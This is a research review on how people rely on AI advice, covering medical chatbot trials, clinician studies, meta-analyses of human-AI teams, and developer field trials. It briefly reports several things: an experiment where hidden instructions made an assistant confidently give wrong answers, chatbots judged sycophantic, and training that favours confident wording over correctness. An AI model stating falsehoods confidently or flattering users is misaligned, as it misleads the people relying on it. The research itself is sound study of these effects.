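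The result on level of care matters more to a patient, because her treatment depends much more on where she goes than on what she calls the illness. It is also the fairer comparison. An answer about conditions counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when asked directly, that explains part of the 60-point gap. Participants and models both had to pick a single level of care, and there the gap was about 13 points. That was still enough to cancel the models' advantage over the control group, since people using them chose no better than the control group did.

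### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Of the 60-point gap between the models alone and the people using them, about 26 points were lost by the end of the conversation and at least 34 more when people wrote their final answers.

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to understand the earlier loss. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a user in Britain.

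Two people described the headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light that come with bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but a detail one of them left out may account for some of the difference. Only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign.

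The later loss occurred when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. This is the discrimination problem that Guo and colleagues measured, in a setting where few users know enough to solve it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar pattern when five doctors and ten laypeople rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The doctors' ratings clearly separated the three models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. Laypeople even found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors judged them more accurate and complete, though ten laypeople is a very small sample.

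Bean and colleagues found that people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although their choices had been no better than the control group's.

Because the researchers assigned both the scenario and the tool, the experiment isolates how people get answers from a model and use them to make decisions. The poor results cannot come from people saving their hardest problems for the chatbot. The assignment also means that the experiment cannot show which symptoms people would take to a chatbot, or whether they would consult one at all. Participants were not in pain, and a wrong choice had no consequences for them. Real patients also know things about their own bodies that no written scenario contains, and fear might make them describe their symptoms more or less carefully. Still, the experiment recorded actual decisions. According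 to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, research on whether people follow chatbots' medical advice has relied largely on what they say they intend to do.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers often test medical knowledge with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether such questions would have predicted their results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than participants' score on level of care, and in all 30 it was higher than their score on naming conditions.

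The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them, so subtracting a fixed amount from the scores would not correct for the gap. In several pairings, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

Another cheap test replaces the human user with a second language model. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it the scenario and let it consult each of the three chatbots. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models alone.

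The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. On naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they are precise enough to rule out a one-for-one relationship between results for simulated and real patients.

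### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have long since replaced all three that they tested. They regard their results as a lower bound, and think it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will lead to better results for users. A model that already names a relevant condition in 95% of complete scenarios has little room to improve on that task, but it could help more by asking users for information they leave out.

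In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). They wrote four scripts in which a patient opens with a short, misspelled message that makes a possibly serious problem sound minor. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote about throwing up and suspected food poisoning. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, but none of the models had asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply.

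The models did better when the danger was obvious. When a patient wrote only that their chest hurt, all three replied with emergency warning signs and questions. When patients said they planned to do something risky, such as going to sleep, the models corrected them in 8 of 9 cases. After Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, the models also stopped advising first in all 12 conversations.

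The study used scripts rather than human participants and ran each script once per model and condition. Early advice is not always unsafe, and in 8 of the 12 original conversations the first reply also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency. The study shows that mid-2026 models could still leave a user's incomplete first message unexamined. It cannot show how many people would act on the early advice, so it does not establish whether repeating the experiment by Bean and colleagues would produce better results today.

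### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Medicine might be an unusually difficult test because symptoms are hard to describe. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people questions that they could retype into a chatbot. The 396 questions, on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, came from MMLU, the same exam-style benchmark that Vafa and colleagues used. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered some questions alone and others after talking to a chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each right answer.

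Here the chatbots did help. When people tried a question alone before consulting the chatbot, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. But the gap between models was much smaller among users than on the benchmark. GPT-4o alone scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama alone. Its users scored 9 points higher than Llama's when they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points higher when they tried the question first.

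The gap between GPT-4o and Llama was smaller when people used them than when the models answered alone. People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did better than the model alone on 44% of questions, partly because they noticed some of its mistakes, and worse on 39%.

Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o alone got right in all 50 attempts but that people using it got wrong. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o had given the right answer and the person hadn't used it. In another 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Often the user had asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a figure needed for a calculation. So in nearly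 two thirds of these failures GPT-4o hadn't clearly given the right answer, whereas in the medical experiment more of the loss came after the model had given it.

Some of the mismatch comes from the way people run benchmarks and would be easy to fix. Testers often require a model to answer with a single letter, and scores obtained that way differed from users' results by an average of 21 points. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer freely and extracted its choice afterwards, the difference fell to 10 points. Even then, the model's accuracy on individual questions correlated only about 0.45 with users' accuracy. The correlation would have been about 0.9 if the two had differed only by chance.

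Chang and colleagues also tried to improve simulated users by training GPT-4o on the real conversations. The untrained version had made too few of the mistakes people make, as in the medical experiment. On new questions, training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for those consulting GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those consulting Llama. For Llama, however, the trained simulator was barely better than the much simpler method of letting the model answer the questions freely on its own, which gave a correlation of 0.61.

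### Radiologists and physicians

Early experiments with professionals were discouraging, although one might expect professionals to lose less of the AI's accuracy than laypeople do, because they know which details matter and can judge an answer. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Bean and colleagues cite, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reports that the data cover 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays. In one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, with random variation in whether they saw the AI's estimate and the patient's history. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the finding as people discounting the AI when it is right.

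Goh and colleagues had a similar result in 2024 with 50 physicians and GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why physicians with GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

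The next trial by Goh's group tested how 92 physicians managed patients rather than how they diagnosed them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Physicians with GPT-4 still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

More recent trials show larger benefits. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who got an AI's opinion before making their own diagnosis with clinicians who got it afterwards. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) tested 11 radiologists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered exam questions on skin disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trial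 of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians were given difficult kidney cases, and some of them saw suggestions from GPT-5. In all four studies, assisted professionals scored higher than unassisted ones but lower than the AI alone.

| Study | Professionals without AI (%) | Professionals with AI (%) | AI alone (%) |
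|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82 and 85 | 90 |
| *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* | 69.8 | 74.3 | 82.4 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The 87.5% figure follows from Chanda and colleagues' counts of how often the physicians and the AI agreed and disagreed.

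In the kidney trial, the shortfall comes from how clinicians used the suggestions, because they saw a fixed set and did not have to write requests to a chatbot. Underreliance led to far more wrong answers than overreliance. In 178 cases, a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

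In that trial, clinicians who were about to see AI suggestions were right 25.4% of the time beforehand, compared with 37.2% for those who worked without AI throughout. The assisted clinicians may have put less effort into a first answer that they expected to revise. The 20-point difference between the two groups after the assisted group saw the suggestions is therefore a safer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the assisted group.

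The physicians in the skin-disease study used CORA, a system that looks up guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answer. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could host itself. In 171 decisions, CORA was right and the physician was at first wrong. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these and kept a wrong one in 61 (36%). In 48 decisions, CORA was wrong and the physician was at first right, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 (35%). The rates were nearly the same, but missed corrections outnumbered harmful switches because CORA was right in far more of these decisions.

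Physicians were much more likely to follow CORA when they thought a cited passage supported its answer. This was reasonable on the whole, since CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians found a supporting passage and on 66% of the others. Physicians who saw support accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who did not. But when the advice was wrong and they had the right answer, they kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 if they did not.

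Those 48 cases are a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. They also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may have come from simply reconsidering the question.

People with less training may gain more from a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the assisted students and none of the unassisted students gave the correct diagnosis.

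It may also matter who makes the final decision. The brain tumour study also tested the reverse arrangement, in which the model gave the assessment with support from a radiologist. Accuracy was 84.1%, slightly above the 82.4% for the model alone and well above the 74.3% for radiologists supported by the model. The 1.7-point gain over the model alone is small, but it suggests that the radiologists knew something useful that the usual arrangement wasted.

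### When a person with AI beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them involved older kinds of AI that classify or predict. The paper measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results on different scales could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

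People usually did better with AI than without it. Outscoring the better of the person alone and the AI alone is a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which of them will do better, and luck slightly inflates the higher of two measured scores.

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In classifying bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust advice about it. If that is right, a model's benchmark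 score becomes a worse guide to assisted results as the model's lead over its users grows.

Results also depended on the type of task. When people had to choose among set options, those with AI did 0.27 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did 0.19 better, though this could have been chance. Nearly all the medical experiments above involve a choice or a diagnosis, so they may understate how well people with AI do at writing or design.

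Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. As of October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. This shortfall remained even though the newer systems were much more capable. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which appears with a delay, so it contains little evidence about the latest models.

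The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. When the work is divided this way, a person doesn't have to judge a complete answer that she may not be able to check. Studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments that directly test whether dividing it helps.

Participants in most of these studies had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice, and never revealed the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people found out whether they had been right. In those conditions, people with AI outperformed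 the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.12, while in the rest they fell short by 0.17, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. The combination was ahead by 0.30 with explanations and feedback, but behind by 0.31 with explanations alone. Explanations may help people only if they can learn which ones to believe. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

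Records from ordinary hospital work show that professionals change how they use an AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, a change that a one-session experiment would have missed. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may merely have got used to accepting its findings.

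## Laboratory experiments: when people choose to use AI

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the cases that people worked on with an AI system, but outside the laboratory people decide when to use one. They could do better than a benchmark score suggests if they used AI where it helps most and did everything else without it.

### AI for simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied when people choose to use AI, with 2,691 paid participants and 24 tasks. The tasks were an easy and a harder version of each of twelve types, and all take less than five minutes without help. For example, one easy task was to add 27 and 56, and its harder version was to add seven numbers. The researchers registered their plans for all three studies before collecting data.

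In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot running GPT-4o below the answer box. They used it for 47% of the tasks. People in a separate sample were asked only how they would prefer to do each task, and they chose AI for 33%. The gap between use and stated preference was wider for easy tasks (38% against 20%) than for harder ones (57% against 46%). For five tasks, about 2% of people on average said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who had the chatbot used it.

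The second study randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with the chatbot. Another 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take each way. They expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. Their predictions for people working alone were about right, but people with AI took 86 seconds instead of the predicted 43. On easy tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Writing the request took longer on average than dealing with the reply, even though 41% of requests were copied straight from the instructions.

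Yu and colleagues compared different groups so that stating a preference or making a prediction wouldn't influence how people then did the tasks, although 307 people were in both samples of the second study. The comparison therefore shows that people use AI more than similar people say they would, but not that any individual misjudged her own habits. The question was also about preference, and someone can sincerely prefer to do her own sums and still use a chatbot that is already on the screen.

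Yu and colleagues call much of this use inefficient, which is a little harsh. In the randomized comparison, AI reduced people's reported effort from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale. The reduction was smaller than people expected, but taking ten extra seconds to avoid some thinking can be reasonable. The timings also don't capture any benefit to accuracy, because they exclude wrong and poor answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers people gave alone and 2.3% of those they gave with AI.

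People did use AI more on the harder tasks, where it helped more. AI saved an average of 7.5 seconds per task but added 10 seconds on easy tasks, so if easy and harder tasks were equally common, it saved about 25 seconds on harder ones. If AI also saves as much time for people who choose it as for people assigned to it, then at the rates of use in the first study it would save 5.2 seconds per task, despite all the unnecessary requests. Using it at the same overall rate but equally often on both kinds of task would save 3.6 seconds. Never using it on easy tasks, and using it just as often on harder ones, would save 7.1.

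In the third study, researchers assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started alone used AI about as often as a control group that had only filled in a personality questionnaire, so the difference came from using AI. People who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

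Yu and colleagues see a risk that using AI leads people to use it more. But they measured the later choices within minutes, so people may have just continued what they were already doing. The results also depend on trivial tasks, paid participants with little at stake and a separate chat window. Asking for help would take less time if the assistant could already see the task. The studies counted anyone who sent the chatbot a message as using AI, including people who only wanted to check their own answer, so the results show how often people asked for output, not how often they acted on it.

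### How people react to mistakes

People might learn where an AI system is useful by watching it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

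Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. Anyone whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price paid that price, wrote a request and won 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents among those who had seen three and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

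A participant who cared only about expected earnings, and who thought the tool would succeed as often for her as in the demonstrations, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. These bids fall by 20 cents from first to last, but participants' actual bids fell by only 6. Participants also undervalued the tool most when it performed best, which looks like underreliance. Some of this underbidding may be reasonable, since they had to write their own requests and may have doubted whether they could do it well.

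Whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams made little difference to how much people bid to use it. They bid an average of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, partly because Dreyfuss and Raux had found that a mistake on an easy task lowers people's estimate of an AI's accuracy more than a mistake on a hard one. The bids are averaged over all the diagrams people bid on, so they reflect how much people wanted to use the tool overall, but not whether people avoided it on the kind of diagram it had got wrong.

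### Predicting what an AI will choose

When a decision has no right answer, whether to leave it to an AI depends on whether the AI would choose as the user would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested in January 2025 whether people can predict this. They had 300 people make nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, with a bonus for accurate predictions.

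In every decision, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. With 100 tokens to share with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a gamble with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, people risked 32 of their 100 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would risk 36, but it risked 12.

People also expected the AI's choices to resemble their own. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of generative AI were no better at predicting its choices. In a later experiment, people projected their own preferences onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

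He and colleagues use a simple model to show how such mistakes can make a better AI worse for its user. In the model, a woman's loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best choice. She can make a default choice with an expected loss of 1, put effort into studying the problem, or leave the decision to an AI. She believes the AI's errors are half their actual size.

If the AI is always off by 2.1 units, she thinks it is off by 1.05 and expects a loss of 1.10. Her default choice has a loss of 1, so she doesn't use the AI. Developers then reduce the error to 1.9. She now expects a loss of 0.90 and leaves the decision to the AI whenever the effort of studying the problem would be a greater loss than that. Her actual loss is 3.61, compared with 1 for her default choice. As in the example from Vafa and colleagues, the better system gives her worse results because she uses it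 differently.

The experiment tested people's predictions but never let them delegate a decision, so the overreliance is inferred from the model, not observed. GPT-4o also had to answer without reasoning first and had no information about the user's preferences, which a real user could describe. Newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think the tendency to project one's own preferences will last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the AI would choose.

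### Difficult tasks

Relying more on a system in cases where it performs worse is clearly harmful. But people may be right to rely on it more in cases where they perform worse themselves, because they would also do worse without it.

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the extra use of AI on harder tasks was probably of the second, harmless kind, because adding seven numbers takes a person much longer than adding two, while the extra numbers make little difference to a chatbot.

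In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This shows that people still relied heavily on the model where it was weak and could only partly tell good suggestions from bad. The figures do not show that people relied on the model more as it became less certain.

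People also did poorly on these questions, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion got only 28.9% of the questions right. Seeing the model's answers made people much more accurate than working unaided when the model was right, and made no clear difference when it was wrong. Following the model so often was therefore better on balance than ignoring it, even on questions that were hard for the model.

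### Confident wording

Language models usually state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an intuitive answer that is wrong. Two thirds of the participants could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the intuitive wrong answer to the others.

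People consulted the assistant on just over half the puzzles, equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, since they couldn't know in advance which it would be. They followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". People with access to the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for people without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

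The harm was smaller than one would expect from the 80%. Across all the puzzles, including those on which people didn't consult the assistant, they followed it on about 50% of the ones it got right and 42% of the ones it got wrong. If both kinds were equally common, its reliance-weighted score was about 54%, slightly above its plain average of 50%. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, or about 51% on average. Many people who accepted the wrong answer would probably have thought of it themselves, because it was the intuitive one.

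The experiment did not include wrong answers in hesitant wording, so it cannot show how much the confident wording mattered. Shaw believes it matters, and told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "carries few markers of doubt". The review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how training can encourage confident wording. People take plain statements as confident, and the human raters whose judgements help train models often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

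Confident wording could lead people to rely on a system more where it is less accurate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research which found that models answering in English are less accurate when they express certainty. If people follow those answers more readily, the covariance between reliance and accuracy will tend to be negative. This inference combines findings from separate studies. An experiment that measured both the accuracy of naturally confident answers and how often people acted on them would provide the most convincing evidence.

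People respond to some signs of error. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers. But inconsistency is only a rough guide, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people in such experiments respond more to whether answers are consistent than to whether they are correct.

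Convincing advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, yet donations did not differ between the groups. People may be harder to sway about their money than about the answer to a puzzle. A survey of participants' trust in the chatbots would have been a misleading measure of how much they relied on them.

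### Time pressure

Time pressure leaves people less time to check an AI's answer and less time to work out their own. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants consulted the AI on 49.9% of puzzles and followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 53.9% and 75% for participants without a time limit. Reliance therefore did not rise under time pressure, and the AI was no less accurate. But people did worse on their own, solving 33% of puzzles without AI, compared with 47% for those with unlimited time.

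Under time pressure, people who rejected a wrong AI answer were also less likely to find the right one. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%. Under time pressure, the figures were 6.2% and 13.8%.

Professionals in a hurry did rely on AI somewhat more. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images had a ten-second limit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the experts moved from their first estimate towards the AI's by an average of 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it.

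The AI made the same predictions with or without the time limit, but the experts' average error without AI help rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the limit. So it was reasonable for the experts to rely more on the AI when time was limited. With its help, their average error was 11.7 points without a time limit and 12.2 with one.

Averages can hide serious mistakes. A tumour sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for a common type of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether estimates fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the AI corrected an expert who had been wrong. Harmful changes were equally common with and without the time limit (19 each). The resulting estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but this difference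 is uncertain because there were so few cases.

In both experiments, time pressure impaired people's performance but not the system's. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure increases reliance. A countdown is also a poor substitute for an emergency, which adds danger and fear.

### Testing ways to reduce overreliance

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so underreliance did not increase.

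Money and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone, raising their accuracy from 42% to 64%. With AI, accuracy rose from 50% to 63%. The AI, which was still wrong about half the time, raised the control group's accuracy by about 7 points but on average didn't help people who received money and feedback. These comparisons are rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Outside a laboratory, few people learn immediately whether an answer was right.

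Higher stakes can also make people ask for less advice. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. They were also more willing to admit they didn't know, and more accurate when advice was available. The woman with the tax return, by contrast, relied on the chatbot most where the stakes were highest. The experiment's stakes were small payments, though, and asking less often helps only if the advice is poor.

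Another approach is to show people how uncertain the AI is, but the effects depend on how the uncertainty is shown. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested cues at three levels of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them spot its mistakes. Cues about relations within the output led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the cues as a substitute for checking. A single cue for the whole output made people less confident in their own final answers.

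Warnings that reduce reliance may also make people reject good advice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a comparison in which several remedies reduced overreliance but did not make reliance more appropriate. Similarly, the doctor in the fracture-scan example made fewer correct diagnoses by simply following the AI less often. Hiding the AI's answer may work better. In the experiments on low-confidence questions, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same pattern of overreliance.

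Asking people to think before they consult an AI can lead to worse results when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay, as city councillors, on whether to accept the polluter's offer. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and a GPT-4o chatbot was available at different stages.

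| When the chatbot was available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had to start alone scored about half as much as those who had the chatbot throughout. Many said that by the time they got the chatbot, they could no longer make good use of it. Here the rule forced them into underreliance. When people had 30 minutes, those who started alone scored higher. The differences between individual groups were then small enough to be due to chance, but there is strong evidence that the effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how long people had.

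Even with 30 minutes, people who started alone and used the chatbot at the end scored no higher than people who never used it. Their arguments were more balanced, though, with the numbers for and against the offer differing by an average of 3.4, compared with 4.4 for people without a chatbot. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of what they had read, correctly summarizing the equivalent of 2.0 documents, compared with 3.0 for those who never had it. Participants rated their own critical thinking almost the same across the groups, so they probably could not have told which arrangement suited them best.

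## Field trials: effects on work, care and learning

Most of the laboratory tasks were short and low-stakes. In field trials, people use AI for their own work or study over weeks or months, and researchers measure outcomes such as a shop's profits or a patient's recovery.

Field trials measure different effects depending on who decides when people use AI. If researchers assign AI to random tasks, they estimate the average of d in the formula for the average gain, where d is the benefit of using AI in each case. If they instead give people access and let them decide when to use it, they estimate the result of people's actual reliance, which is the average of w × d, where w is how much people rely on AI.

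Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on each of half an office's tasks and wastes 10 minutes on each of the others. Researchers who assign it to random tasks will find an average saving of 5 minutes per assigned task. Researchers who give the staff free access will find an average saving of 10 minutes across all tasks if people use it only where it helps, and an average loss of 5 minutes if they use it only where it doesn't. Some trials combine the two designs. Researchers decide when people see the AI's advice, and people decide whether to follow it.

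### Software developers

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do the same complex programming task, with or without a set of AI features. Engineers with AI took about 21% less time, though the estimate is very uncertain. The researchers assigned both the task and the tool, so the trial can't show whether engineers would choose to use AI on the right tasks.

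*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen developers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

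The trial allowed developers to use AI on some tasks but didn't require it, so it measured the effect of permission rather than use. If the slowdown wasn't due to chance, the developers chose to use AI in ways that slowed them down and didn't notice, which is a form of overreliance. But the trial ran from February to June 2025, mostly with the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and its result no longer describes current tools.

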